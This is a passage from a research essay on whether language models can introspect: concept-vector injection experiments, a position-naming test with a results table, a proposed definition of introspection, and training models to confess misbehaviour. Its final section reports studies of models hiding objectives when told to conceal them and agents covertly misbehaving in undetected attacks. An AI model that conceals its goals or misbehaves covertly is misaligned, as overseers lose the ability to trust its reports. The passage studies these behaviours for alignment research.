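The absence of false reports does not answer Hahami and colleagues' objection that an injection may cause a general shift toward "yes", because trials without an injection would have no such shift and so no false reports. Macar and colleagues have better evidence from injecting vectors in opposite directions. If detection depended on how far a vector pushed the model along a single direction toward "yes", a vector and its opposite could not both trigger it. For pairs of easily detected concepts, the vector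 from one concept to the other and its opposite both triggered detection 23.3% of the time. This counts against a simple push toward "yes", but it does not rule out a general loss of certainty, which vectors in either direction could cause.

Macar and colleagues traced the detection of injections to two groups of internal features. One group normally promotes the answer "no", and the other responds to injections by suppressing the first. Training the model to refuse certain requests also reduced detection. When they removed the direction associated with refusal, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model's denial that it noticed anything may therefore partly reflect how it was trained to describe itself.

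Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, designed a task that avoids yes-or-no answers. The model sees ten labelled words, and the researchers either add a concept vector at one of them or change nothing. The model must name the affected position or answer "none". The researchers read its answer from the logits for its first word, so it cannot get clues from its own reply. These are averages over six ways of labelling the positions:

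| Model | Named the right position after an injection | Answered "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Random vectors of the same size gave results below chance, so a large disturbance alone is not enough to produce the successful results. The models also did poorly when the researchers wrote the concept word into the text instead of injecting it, which makes it less likely that the models were just noticing an odd word. However, Zou and colleagues tested only concepts that had worked well in earlier trials, so success rates would probably be lower for concepts chosen at random.

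They also found that one group of attention heads affected whether the model reported a change, and a separate group affected which position it named. Restoring the first group to its normal outputs could make the model answer "none" even when the second group still carried the position. In that case, information about the change was present late in the network but did not reach the report.

### What an outsider could work out

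Even an accurate report that depends on an internal state may not be introspection in a useful sense. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, use the example of temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. A model might infer from the odd wording of its text that its temperature is high, but any other reader could do the same.

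They propose that a process counts as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about the AI's internal states than a third party could get with the same amount of computation or less. In their experiments, models could meet a weaker definition when reasoning about their temperature but fail this one. Lindsey finds this definition more convincing than several others. It also fits the rule that a model must report an injected thought before naming the concept, because once "amphitheaters" has appeared in an odd place, a reader can guess what the researcher injected.

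By this standard, an agent that correctly reports running the tests has not shown introspection, because an outsider can get the same information from the log very reliably and with little effort. An agent that rereads its transcript before answering is not introspecting either, but it is more likely to be right.

A log does not show whether the agent relied on a result. Replaying the run with a failed test could show this, but it takes much more work than asking the agent. If agents could answer reliably, they would have the kind of access that Song and colleagues require. Such answers might draw on the cached trace behind models' source reports, but so far that trace may show only that the evidence was available.

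### Training models to report on themselves

Developers have begun to train models to give honest accounts of their own conduct. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes OpenAI's work on "confessions", in which a model writes a separate confession after its main answer. The reward for an honest confession does not depend on how well the model did the task, so admitting a fault does not lower it. The trained models rarely failed to report misbehaviour.

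*Split Personality Training* adds a small set of weights to the main model to create a separate honest persona that reports on it. These weights are switched off while the main model works, so training the persona cannot change the main model's behaviour. Training for confessions, by contrast, changes the same weights that the model uses for its tasks.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, had models make factual errors and then trained them to admit the errors. The models also became more likely to admit hidden objectives during questioning, even when instructed to conceal them. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, trained agents to call a reporting tool when they covertly misbehaved. For GPT-4.1, this cut undetected successful attacks from 56% to 6%.

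These results suggest that training can make models more likely to admit what they have done. Such training would help less if an agent has mistaken its own prediction for a result, because the agent would not have detected the mistake.

A developer could train for this case directly by using logs to grade each agent's account of what it had checked. The agent might learn to use an internal signal, or just to reread its transcript before answering. Either would make its reports more accurate, and the cache transplant proposed earlier for test results could show which it had learned.
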